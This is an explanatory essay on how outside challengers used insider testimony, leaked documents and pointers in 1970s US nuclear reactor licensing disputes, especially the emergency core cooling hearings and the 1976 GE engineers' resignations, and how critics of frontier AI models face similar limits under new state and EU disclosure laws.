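# Insider evidence in nuclear licensing disputes and in frontier AI

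## How outsiders contest a safety decision and what they cannot see

Insider evidence is testimony, documents or leads from current or former employees of the company behind a hazardous technology, its contractors or its regulator. Groups that opposed American nuclear power plants in the 1970s and 1980s relied heavily on it. Engineers resigned and testified, government researchers contradicted official policy, and internal reports came out through leaks and subpoenas. Since 2024, staff have also left the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and some have disclosed what they saw there.

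In both nuclear licensing and frontier AI, the party that claims a reactor or a model is safe also ran the tests, wrote the reports and employs most of the people who understand them. An outsider who doubts the claim starts with whatever that party chose or was required to release.

### Licensing a reactor in the 1970s

Until January 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split the two jobs and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but left the licensing procedure much as it was. Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, described two stages of that procedure.

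A utility first applied for a construction permit, filing an environmental report and a Preliminary Safety Analysis Report, which described the design and the reasons for thinking it safe. The agency's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of up to fifteen experts from outside government, reviewed the application for about a year. A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, with one lawyer and two technically qualified members, then held a public hearing, whether or not anyone objected. To grant the permit, the agency had to find "reasonable assurance" that the utility could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

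The second stage, the operating licence, came when the plant was well advanced and the utility had spent most of the money. The board held a hearing at this stage only if someone with an affected interest asked for one. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the AEC postpone its definitive safety finding on the Fermi reactor near Detroit until the operating stage. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that the agency would be reluctant to refuse a licence after so much had been spent, because "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

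An intervenor was a person or group that the board admitted as a party. Hansell explained how to become one in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for such groups. The petitioner had to file within the period given in an official notice, usually thirty to sixty days, and show a personal stake. Living or working thirty or forty miles from the plant was generally enough, but a customer's interest in the electricity bill was not. The petitioner also had to submit contentions, the specific issues it wanted the board to decide, and give a basis for each. Hansell knew of no other federal regulator with such a requirement. The requirement mattered a great deal because few boards looked far beyond the contentions in front of them, so a defect that outsiders didn't know about was unlikely to come up.

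For years, according to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, an intervenor had to state the basis for a contention with "reasonable specificity" but needed no evidence, and could copy contentions from another reactor's case. At the Shearon Harris plant, intervenors proposed 500 contentions. The board admitted 60 for discovery, the stage at which parties must hand over documents and answer questions, and after two years of negotiation it held hearings on about ten.

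The agency came to regard this as a fishing expedition and a cause of delay. A Federal Power Commission survey cited by Gross weakens the charge of delay. Across 28 plants due to start up in 1973, legal challenges accounted for nine plant-months of delay, compared with 84 for poor labour productivity. The NRC still tightened the rule in 1989. Since then, petitioners have had to offer alleged facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the applicant, so they need supporting material before discovery begins.

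Once admitted, an intervenor could offer evidence, cross-examine witnesses and demand documents on the same footing as the utility and the agency's staff. Gross thought these rights close to worthless, since the staff had usually settled its objections with the utility before the hearing opened. Hansell noted that, up to 1982, the NRC had never refused a power plant licence, which gives her some support. He still thought intervention worth the trouble, because staff who expected cross-examination did a more careful review. He credited intervenors with showing that the Browns Ferry plant's design had one room for spreading its control cables, not the two the utility claimed. A fire that started in that room had crippled the plant for months. At Black Fox in Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a permit that would have let the plant discharge radioactive material three miles upstream of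 a Tulsa suburb's water intake.

### Where the ordinary evidence ran out

Outsiders usually started with the public file, which held the application and much of the correspondence about it. But the reactor's manufacturer often supplied the important technical reports, and it could claim them as proprietary, meaning confidential for commercial reasons.

*Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Third Circuit, 1977) upheld the NRC's rule for handling companies' claims that documents were confidential. Under the rule, a company that wanted a document withheld had to explain why in an affidavit. The agency decided whether the document contained a trade secret or other confidential information. If it did, the agency weighed the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for a decision. Even if the agency withheld the document,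 others might still see it under a protective order, which lets named people read confidential material provided they do not disclose it. A company whose claim was rejected had at least thirty days to ask for the document back, and the agency then had to return it unpublished. The only exception was for information that became the basis for a general rule, so in a licensing case the company could still keep a document from the public after the agency had rejected its claim.

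Under a protective order, an intervenor's lawyer may read the report and question a witness about it in a closed hearing. The drawback is that the lawyer cannot show it to the press or to an independent engineer whom the order does not name.

Discovery worked best against the other parties to a case, and the manufacturer was often not one of them. When intervenors in the Illinois Zion plant case wanted to question a Westinghouse representative and obtain a list of documents, they had to request a subpoena. According to a 1974 appeal memorandum in the NRC's files, the licensing board compared what the intervenors wanted with what the utility and the staff had already given them, and was not convinced that they had been unable to ask "much earlier". That test is hard to meet for anyone who has only just learned that a document exists.

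Some boards recognised the circularity. In one order in the NRC's records, a board noted that the utility and the staff objected to contentions most often for being too vague. It sustained some of those objections but rejected others because the intervenors had so little information with which to be specific.

Groups without a case of their own tried to build one through cross-examination, which was cheaper than hiring a witness. But they could question only people who testified. The Advisory Committee's report went into the record without its members facing questions, so, as Hansell explained, a board could not base a finding on it in a contested case. The Government Accountability Office's *Licensing Practices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) described instances in which NRC staff had failed to pass important information even to the boards, and attributed these more to the staff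 members involved than to the agency's procedures.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request a federal agency's records, offered a way around the hearing, but it was slow. Opponents of a plant in Indiana sued the AEC in October 1972 for records they said they needed in a licensing case, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana issued its decision, *Porter County Chap., Etc. v. United States Atom. En. Com'n* (1974), 22 months later. The Act also exempted internal deliberation. In *Comey v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973), the Seventh Circuit held that this exemption did not cover purely factual passages in the Advisory Committee's internal memoranda if the agency could separate them from the rest. An outsider might therefore get the measurements in a working paper without learning that its author found them alarming.

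Intervenors still needed experts, but Gross described "a virtual conspiracy of silence" among them. Nearly every nuclear specialist worked for the industry or the AEC, and those who did not often had consulting contracts or research grants to lose. Intervenors had to rely on inexperienced graduate students and scientists from neighbouring fields. They were also short of money. Gross cited an average of about $100,000 for a serious intervention, compared with the $500,000 to $1 million a utility might budget for its side.

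Congress considered two amendments in 1974 that would have helped intervenors. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have paid the costs of those who needed the help and had something to contribute. Senator Lee Metcalf's would have let parties obtain technical studies and expert witnesses at the NRC's initial expense, and Gross read it as letting the agency's own reactor specialists assist citizens without fear of reprisal. House negotiators struck out both. If Metcalf's amendment had survived, intervenors might have obtained through an official channel some of what they later got from defectors and leaks.

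### What an insider can supply

An insider can supply three sorts of thing, and they behave differently in a hearing.

Testimony is an account under oath of what a person did, saw or concluded at work. It carries the authority of experience, and the other side can question the witness about errors, grudges or outdated knowledge. Witnesses suffer for testifying and often lose their careers; federal law did not specifically protect nuclear workers who reported hazards until 1978. A document, such as a test report or an internal review, does not depend on anyone's memory. But it may be a draft, or later work may have answered it, and a company can argue that it is proprietary. A pointer is the information that a certain document, test or problem exists. It proves nothing by itself, but without the insider having to appear, it lets outsiders replace a request for "all documents about containment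 safety" with a request for one report by title and date, which a board finds harder to dismiss as vague and a company finds harder to overlook.

To judge how much this material was worth, it helps to ask whether the challengers could have got it some other way, whether their opponents got to test it, and whether it changed a decision.

Hansell attributed the discovery of the Browns Ferry cable room to persistence, which is a reason to ask whether such facts can be found without an insider. An insider's main contribution may be to save time, by revealing in the first year of a case a fact that would otherwise have surfaced in the third. Allegations need testing because outsiders cannot tell a sound one from one that is merely striking. If a board could not rely on a distinguished committee's report without cross-examination, an anonymous leak should be tested at least as strictly.

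The hardest question to settle is whether a decision changed. At the Bailly plant in Indiana, the utility obtained its construction permit over the intervenors' objections and later cancelled the project. Hansell attributed the cancellation to lower demand for power, rising costs and growing doubts about building twenty miles from Chicago. The intervenors may have added to those doubts, but they did not win their case. No licence had been refused by 1982, so refusal is too narrow a measure of whether decisions changed. A new licence condition, a design change, a stricter general rule or a test the agency would otherwise have skipped also counts, if someone can trace it to the evidence.

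### Contesting a frontier AI deployment

Someone who thinks a company is about to release a dangerous AI model has no construction permit to oppose. The nearest thing to a public file is what the developer publishes, which typically includes a safety framework and a system card. The framework states what risks the company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The system card reports test results and safeguards for a particular model.

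Some other hazardous industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for an AI model might claim that the model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, break that claim into steps, and attach test results to each. A critic could then challenge a particular step. A framework and a list of scores may not include such an argument, in which case the critic first has to guess how the company got from one to the other.

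Three American states have laws written for these models. California's applies from 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois apply from 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026). California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law is much milder than an earlier bill, which would have required annual independent audits. SB 53 also dropped a requirement to disclose testing. It lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, restrictions similar to those that opponents of nuclear plants faced.

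New York's RAISE Act will closely resemble California's law because of an amendment signed in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), drawn up in January from the amending bill, shows some differences. New York would give developers 72 hours to report an incident and would let regulators write detailed rules.

Illinois goes further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits and the safety framework duty start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2027 a covered developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has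 a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This condition is a little like a licence, but as DLA Piper describes it, the developer only has to file and pay, without any finding that the model is safe.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Providers give detailed technical documentation to the authorities on request, but not to the public. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but gives the complainant no right to see documents or question the company.

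None of these duties gives an outsider party status, discovery or a hearing before deployment. Developers owe them to a government office, an auditor or the public. Someone with grounds for an ordinary lawsuit can seek the company's documents in court, but those grounds usually arise only after some harm or broken promise. FOIA applies to federal agencies, not private developers, so a request can produce only what a company has already given the government.

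AI critics have one advantage over intervenors in nuclear licensing disputes, which is that they can run their own tests. Anyone with an account can probe a released model and publish what it does, whereas no citizens' group could run its own loss-of-coolant test on a reactor. But these tests cover only the released version, with its safeguards on. Outside testers need the developer's invitation to examine a model still inside the company or one without those safeguards.

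## Government researchers and the emergency cooling hearings, 1971 to 1973

In 1971 a small group of scientists in Massachusetts, most of whom knew little about reactor engineering, began to ask whether a nuclear plant could cool its core after losing its water. They took the question to a national hearing the following year, where much of their best evidence came from the Atomic Energy Commission's own researchers and files.

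### From Pilgrim to Idaho

The case began with Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate working on a Harvard study of the costs of generating electricity. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the group he joined, describes how he came across an AEC notice in the spring of 1971 that gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on Boston Edison's application to operate its Pilgrim plant at Plymouth. Ford got little response until a reporter put him in touch with the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969 that worked mostly on weapons policy. The UCS filed its petition a few hours before the deadline.

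At this point the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had no insider. It first objected that the Pilgrim plant was close to Boston and that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in a published opinion, had thought the plant's expected releases of radioactive material excessive. While preparing the case, UCS members contacted groups that were fighting other plants. One group, Businessmen for the Public Interest in Chicago, told them that a model of an emergency cooling system had failed its tests at an AEC site in Idaho in November and December 1970.

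That pointer redirected the whole case, although the UCS would probably have come across the tests anyway. In May 1971, an AEC official asking Congress for more money for safety research acknowledged that the test results were causing concern.

Four UCS members began learning what the emergency cooling system was supposed to do. Ian Forbes, their only nuclear engineer, soon had to return to full-time teaching. That left Ford, the physicist James MacKenzie and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who became the group's main technical expert. Kendall later admitted that when the UCS wrote its first report, he had been unsure of the most basic differences between the two main types of American reactor.

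### What emergency cooling has to do

A large reactor's core holds about a hundred tons of uranium, in oxide pellets stacked inside tens of thousands of thin tubes. The wall of each tube, called the cladding, is made of a zirconium alloy. At full power the centres of the pellets reach about 4,000°F, but the water flowing past the tubes keeps the cladding at around 600°F.

If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water rushes out, much of it as steam. The chain reaction stops because it needs water to slow its neutrons. But the products of earlier fission keep decaying, and in a reactor that has run for some time, their heat alone can melt the core. The emergency system therefore has to inject fresh water and cover the fuel again within a minute or so, as the cladding heats up. The hot zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle.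 The cladding tubes may also swell and burst, narrowing the channels the water has to pass through. After covering the fuel, the system has to keep cooling it for a long time.

If a reactor loses its coolant and the emergency cooling fails, the core starts to melt within minutes and could go through the steel reactor vessel within an hour. The Union of Concerned Scientists scaled up a 1957 Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) study to the size of newer reactors and estimated that a large release in bad weather could kill people 75 miles downwind. The AEC did not dispute that an uncontrolled accident would be serious, but it considered a major loss of coolant highly unlikely and treated emergency cooling as one of several layers of protection.

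Engineers had designed emergency cooling almost entirely from simplified calculations, and the AEC ran the Idaho tests to find out whether those calculations were right. The tests used a small model with a heated core. Computer programs had predicted that the emergency water would cool the core, but the escaping steam swept the water out through the same break. The model was too unlike a commercial reactor to show that a real system would fail, but the result was a stronger reason to doubt the programs.

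The UCS published its report on the tests at a press conference in July 1971, and two television networks covered it that evening. The AEC had already published "Interim Acceptance Criteria" for emergency cooling on 29 June, a few weeks after setting up a task force. The criteria set four limits on the calculated course of an accident, including a peak cladding temperature of 2,300°F, and described the computer models that companies could use to show that a plant stayed within them.

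*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* says that every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. This may understate how hard the criteria were to meet. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) mentions modifications to older reactors that were still unfinished almost two years later.

### The evidence at Oak Ridge

The interim criteria relied on models that assumed the core would keep its shape during the accident. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which did safety research for the AEC, had evidence against this assumption. Fuel rods they heated swelled, buckled and ruptured at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the 2,300°F the criteria permitted.

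The AEC cancelled funding for these experiments in June 1971, soon after the awkward results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at the laboratory, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after a loss of coolant. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show why the AEC cancelled the funding.

The UCS got its first large batch of AEC reports without a leak. An MIT physicist who was visiting Oak Ridge in June 1971 picked some up at Ford's request. Ford collected more in July, when he went to AEC headquarters as a consultant on environmental economics. The reports were unclassified but had not circulated widely. In October the UCS published a critique of the interim criteria, citing the fuel rod results.

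A month later Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge, expecting to disagree with the laboratory's scientists. The scientists largely shared their misgivings, and the three went home with more documents. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* reproduces part of a letter about the visit from Donald Trauger, the laboratory's associate director, to Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC. Kendall had used Oak Ridge data to work out that about 85 per cent of the fuel rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a coolant channel, and he wanted to know whether he was using the data correctly. Trauger told Shaw that Kendall was, within the limits of the data's accuracy.

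This letter is better evidence of the UCS's competence than anything its supporters wrote, because Trauger was reporting to the official whose programme the group was attacking. It also shows that by visiting, the UCS could have its reasoning checked by the people who had made the measurements and learn which of them had doubts, which it could not have done by reading reports. Ford and Kendall later visited the Idaho site and an AEC contractor in Ohio, where managers were less helpful but scientists were still willing to discuss their own work.

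### A national hearing without subpoenas

Intervenors had by now raised emergency cooling in several licensing cases. In November 1971, Ford questioned witnesses at the hearing on Indian Point 2, north of New York City, and in December the licensing board there told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim criteria. UCS sympathisers later described the national hearing as the AEC's response to that board. But the AEC had already published its notice of the hearing on 30 November, according to the Federal Register, so pressure from several cases at once seems a likelier cause.

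The hearing opened on 27 January 1972 before a three-member board. It was a rule-making, so its outcome would apply to all plants of the relevant type. The AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and the Consolidated National Intervenors took part. The Intervenors were a coalition of about sixty organisations and individuals, and the UCS was their technical arm. According to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), this was the first public hearing that allowed outsiders to examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

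Participants could question one another's witnesses, but the AEC refused to let the intervenors subpoena people or documents. To get at the agency's internal disagreements, their lawyer, Myron Cherry, demanded staff memoranda and threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The commissioners then overruled the hearing board and released most of what he wanted. The regulatory staff later presented this as a voluntary release of privileged papers and estimated that participants had received far more than 50,000 pages in total.

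The intervenors received other papers by mail in unmarked envelopes. A member of the AEC's legal staff accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses, the tenth of which was "Never disagree with established policy."

### Dissent under questioning

Morris Rosen headed the AEC branch that studied how reactor systems performed, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. One of the released memoranda, dated 1 June 1971, set out their objections to the draft interim criteria four weeks before the AEC adopted the criteria. They argued that the computer programs could not yet predict the performance of emergency cooling accurately enough to be a clear basis for licensing. The memorandum showed that the task force had heard this objection from its own colleagues before it went ahead with the criteria.

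Both men then testified. Rosen submitted an eighty-page critique saying that the agency was disregarding what was probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff. Colmar said he had known of weaknesses in emergency cooling since February 1970, when he had to correct Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs. That was months before the Idaho tests. He called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and thought reactors should run at reduced power until there was more experimental evidence.

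Cherry asked whether any of the task force members present could not personally support their official testimony. Norman Lauben, who had worked under Rosen, reluctantly raised his hand, becoming the third dissenter. He explained that if one variable in the programs were 20 per cent lower, a cooling system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the task force, thought the criteria were cautious enough. But when Cherry asked whether he or Lauben better understood this point, Hanauer said that Lauben did.

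The visit to Oak Ridge proved useful when the laboratory's witnesses appeared. P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist whose work on fuel rod failure the AEC had stopped, had submitted bland written testimony. Under questioning he was sharply critical, and claimed that many of his colleagues in the laboratories and at headquarters felt the same way. When asked to support this, he read out 28 names. The list was hearsay, and some of the people on it may have had much stronger reservations than others. But Cottrell was on it, and the intervenors had a letter that he and others had sent to headquarters in December 1971, saying they were not certain the interim criteria gave reasonable assurance that emergency cooling would work. One of Cottrell's superiors had tried to retrieve the letter, calling it a draft. Cottrell testified that it was not a draft and that it represented the views of a number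 of the laboratory's safety experts.

Shaw defended the criteria badly. Ford asked him about a formula in the interim criteria for how heat passes from the fuel to the coolant while the water is escaping. Shaw could not say whether it was derived from steady conditions or from rapidly changing ones, like those in this accident. He also could not name any document he had consulted in writing his testimony, which he insisted was entirely his own. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade paper with no obvious reason to favour the intervenors, reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" him. His performance undermined his claim that the criteria already had all the important experimental support they needed, though it was poor evidence about the reactors themselves.

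Ford and Kendall submitted 300 pages of testimony for the UCS, and the manufacturers and others cross-examined them too, for about two weeks in August 1972. The board allowed Ford to answer only for the parts he had written. A Westinghouse lawyer said he would test Kendall on 24 technical disciplines but got no further than the second. When he asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more than Ford and Kendall about any part of emergency cooling, both men deferred to the engineers who had spent their careers on it. Kendall said the trouble at Oak Ridge was that its experts "are not heard", not that they lacked knowledge.

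### Pressure on the researchers

Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety research for Aerojet Nuclear, the AEC's contractor in Idaho. He testified in April 1972 that Shaw's division reviewed his laboratory's safety reports before publication. In its reports on the failed cooling tests, Aerojet had to cut almost all discussion of what the results meant for real emergency systems. When Cherry asked Shaw whether this was censorship, Shaw agreed that it was in a sense, but he defended the practice, saying that reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. Haire disagreed, saying that the editing inhibited open discussion and had little to do with technical disputes. He also said Shaw's deputy had told him, in substance, that the division wanted to avoid public inquiries about safety.

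Several of the dissenters changed jobs. Colmar asked for a transfer. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and he later left the agency. Rosen said he had to regard the move as a promotion, though it left him with only an oversight role in emergency cooling. The move came in early January 1972, before the hearing opened, so it could not have been punishment for his testimony, but it might have been a response to his internal objections.

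Haire's case looks more like reprisal. After he testified, he lost his position and was put in charge of "program development". Officials denied that the move was retaliatory, but Aerojet's president had already warned that an employee whose comments soured relations with the AEC might not keep the same job.

In February 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote to James Schlesinger, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to confirm that he had passed on Schlesinger's request for the laboratory's witnesses to present their views fully. Weinberg added that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. The AEC's regulatory staff pointed out that it had produced twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and Aerojet, and had made available two of its own members who largely disagreed with its original position. The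 AEC therefore tolerated open dissent at the hearing, at least formally, while one of its divisions was limiting what researchers could publish.

### How the AEC and industry replied

In its concluding statement, the staff described the disagreements as "shadings of technical opinion" on a complicated subject. It claimed that the vast majority of knowledgeable experts considered its revised proposals conservative, meaning that calculations based on them would make an accident look worse than it would really be. The staff also complained that the intervenors had spent too long on side issues, despite having more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days to question other parties' witnesses.

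Some of that frustration arose because the AEC had barred the hearing from considering how likely a loss of coolant was, what would happen if emergency cooling failed, or whether a particular manufacturer's design met the criteria. The staff said these matters belonged in other proceedings.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a useful check on both sides, because it was closer to the evidence than the intervenors and did not have to defend the task force. Its members did not testify. The intervenors sent it 86 written questions, but the hearing board disallowed most of them, and the committee answered 17 in October (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1972). It listed thirteen representative features of the approved computer models that experiments had not yet proved conservative, including their treatment of blocked coolant channels, decay heat and cladding brittleness.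 It agreed that formulas derived from steady conditions were not necessarily conservative in a changing accident, and that a factor of 0.8 used to estimate coolant flow through the hottest part of the core was arbitrary.

Even so, the committee concluded that, with suitable inputs and other design rules, there was reasonable assurance that reactors could operate without undue risk to the public. It had reached the same conclusion the previous January in its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), which also called for more experiments and better cooling systems. The committee confirmed much of what Rosen, Colmar and the Oak Ridge researchers had said about the models, but rejected the UCS's conclusion that the AEC had no basis for licensing reactors.

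The manufacturers thought the interim criteria were already too strict. Three of the four used their closing statements to ask the AEC to relax them, and General Electric would accept them as they stood but nothing tighter. Proposed limits on peak cladding temperature went as high as 2,700°F.

### The criteria of December 1973

The commissioners announced their decision on 28 December 1973, after 125 days of hearings and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They adopted essentially what the regulatory staff had proposed.

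| Limit on the calculated accident | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation of the cladding | No separate limit | 17 per cent of its thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen produced by the cladding | Limited | 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Must remain coolable | Must remain coolable |
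| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |

The staff justified the 100°F cut in the temperature limit, along with the new oxidation limit, by experiments on how zirconium becomes brittle. The changes to the calculations probably mattered more than the cut, since a plant passed or failed on a temperature that a computer produced. The Federal Register explained that companies now had to include the swelling and bursting of cladding wherever their models predicted it, and to apply the temperature and oxidation limits at those points. Oak Ridge had measured this swelling and bursting, and the UCS had objected that the interim criteria left it out. The staff also proposed replacing the arbitrary 0.8 factor with a more realistic calculation.

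The new rule closely matches the insiders' evidence in this case, though that evidence could have reached the rule without the hearing. The AEC owned the Oak Ridge data and had called the 1971 criteria interim from the start, so its staff might eventually have made the same corrections unprompted. The intervenors got the objections and the data into a record on which the commissioners had promised to base their decision.

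Kendall called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic". He objected that nobody yet knew enough to say that the systems would work, and lowering the limit on a calculated temperature did not change that. The AEC answered that the calculations contained a good deal of hidden margin, because they assumed that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its maximum power when the pipe broke and that decaying fission products gave off 20 per cent more heat than a proposed industry standard predicted. They also probably overstated the heat left in the fuel after the water escaped, by the equivalent of several hundred degrees. But the AEC conceded that no accepted method could calculate this heat more accurately. It settled the rule before a more elaborate series of "loss-of-fluid tests", which it had scheduled to begin in Idaho in 1974, could show how large the margin was.

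### What happened to the plants and the agency

In the autumn of 1972, while witnesses were still testifying at the national hearing, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the emergency cooling issue and proceed with seventeen new plants. The intervenors felt betrayed, and Kendall came to believe that the AEC had used the hearing mainly to keep the question out of local cases. The hearing did have that effect, whether or not the AEC intended it.

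The staff had suggested that some reactors might have to cut their output by up to 20 per cent until their owners upgraded the cooling systems. Some reactors started up at lower power around this time, but the Advisory Committee's *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) linked those reductions to added restrictions for the densification of fuel pellets, a problem found outside the hearing. The committee called the staff's proposals an improvement. It also wanted manufacturers to keep less technical information proprietary, because secrecy was slowing the work needed to justify any relaxation of the rules.

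The clearest change was inside the AEC. In May 1972, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee tried and failed to take safety research away from Shaw's division. A year later Dixy Lee Ray, Schlesinger's successor as chairman, moved the division's research on conventional reactor safety to a new director, Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the Advisory Committee. Shaw resigned within weeks, at her demand. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* attributes the reorganisation, which came seven months before the final criteria appeared, partly to new leadership and partly to pressure from the intervenors and their allies.

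The dissenters' testimony carried less weight in court. Other opponents of nuclear power asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, citing witnesses at the hearing who had criticised the interim criteria. The AEC refused, saying that none of the experts they cited supported such a drastic step. Colmar had recommended some reduction in power, but that falls well short of closing twenty plants. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. It reasoned that if an agency had to close plants whenever a witness criticised its current rules, it could never safely hold a hearing on how to improve them. The court also held it against the petitioners that they had not taken part in the rule-making.

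The same court also upheld Pilgrim's licence in June 1974, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974), partly because it thought that weighing the costs of running the plant at reduced power, under criteria the AEC had not yet settled, would be too speculative. That December, a year after the final criteria appeared, the AEC ordered a licence change requiring Boston Edison to analyse Pilgrim's emergency cooling again. In a letter the following June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1975) told the company what information it still needed to complete its review.

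## The three General Electric engineers, 1976

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division at San Jose, California, resigned together and told the press that they would campaign full time against new nuclear plants. They had turned against nuclear power altogether, whereas the government researchers who criticised the emergency cooling rules in 1972 had mostly wanted better evidence before the AEC relied on its calculations. But the three engineers also knew a good deal about faults in General Electric's reactors, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry review of one of the most serious, a weakness in the structures meant to contain an accident.

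### Three resignations and a ballot measure

According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, published that month, Hubbard, 38, had designed control rooms and worked with government regulators. Minor, also 38, had been responsible for designing many safety and control systems. Bridenbaugh, 44, had headed an industry group that reviewed containment safety.

In his resignation letter to his manager, Minor (1976) wrote of a "deep conviction" that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet. He thought that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and he feared that a shortage of uranium would force the world to use plutonium as fuel. Anyone might have held these views, and Minor's job gave him no special authority on plutonium. He had more authority when he told reporters that the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry had convinced him that certain safety systems were inadequate, because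 he had designed such systems. "I thought we had built in overkill," he said. All three men also objected to India's test of an atomic bomb and to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa.

The timing made critics suspicious. The three left General Electric to work for the Safeguards Initiative, a measure to curb the building of reactors in California that the state's voters would decide on in June. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that aimed to strengthen human relationships and teach reverence for life. Another member coordinated the resignations and helped stage the announcement for maximum effect. Bridenbaugh admitted that the foundation's classes and discussions might have "sensitized" the three to the hazards of nuclear plants. TIME reported that nobody doubted their sincerity, but that they had offered no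 new arguments to explain their sudden change of mind.

This is a good reason not to count the resignations themselves as evidence about reactors. The three engineers were colleagues who had attended the same group and picked a date that suited a campaign, so they are closer to one witness than to three who had independently lost confidence in different parts of the plant. But the objection has much less force against a specific claim about a cracked pipe or an overloaded support, because an engineer can check the claim whatever the motives of the person who made it.

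General Electric also said that the men had never mentioned to management "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". The engineers replied that they had told their superiors about their doubts. Both could be true, since an engineer can argue for months about one structural problem without telling his manager that he has lost faith in the industry. In a 2011 interview published by Today, Bridenbaugh said he had thought some plants should shut while engineers finished analysing the containment problem. He said General Electric and the utilities "didn't want to do that", so he left. This suggests that he had raised at least that problem, but it is his own recollection from 35 years later.

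California's voters rejected the initiative. In November, voters in six more states defeated measures to restrict nuclear plants, and General Electric's staff magazine, *Monogram* (1976), called the results a decisive victory for the industry. *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, credits the California campaign with a state law, still in force, that bars new nuclear plants until there is a solution for high-level radioactive waste. Even if that credit is fair, these engineers did not have much inside knowledge of waste.

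### The charges before the Joint Committee

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took up the charges within weeks. Its chairman, Senator John Pastore, invited the three men to testify along with Robert Pollard, who had just resigned from the NRC. Shortly before the hearings, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in his column *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that Pastore had been the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades, so the engineers were not facing a friendly committee. The hearings ran from 18 February to 4 March, and the printed record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages.

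Between them, the four witnesses raised concerns about containment structures, vibrating and cracked components, fire protection, electrical systems, control rooms, human error, spent fuel and waste disposal. The three General Electric engineers also mentioned an internal company study of its reactors. They had worked on containment, instruments, controls and control rooms, but they spoke about waste disposal and the spread of nuclear weapons as informed citizens.

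The NRC's chairman, William Anders, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review the charges. He wanted to know whether the witnesses had raised issues the committee did not know about, whether they had presented new information that called for regulatory action, and whether their statements gave any other reason to change the agency's requirements or research. Because two of these questions were about novelty, the review could make a problem that the agency had known about for years and not solved look less serious than it was.

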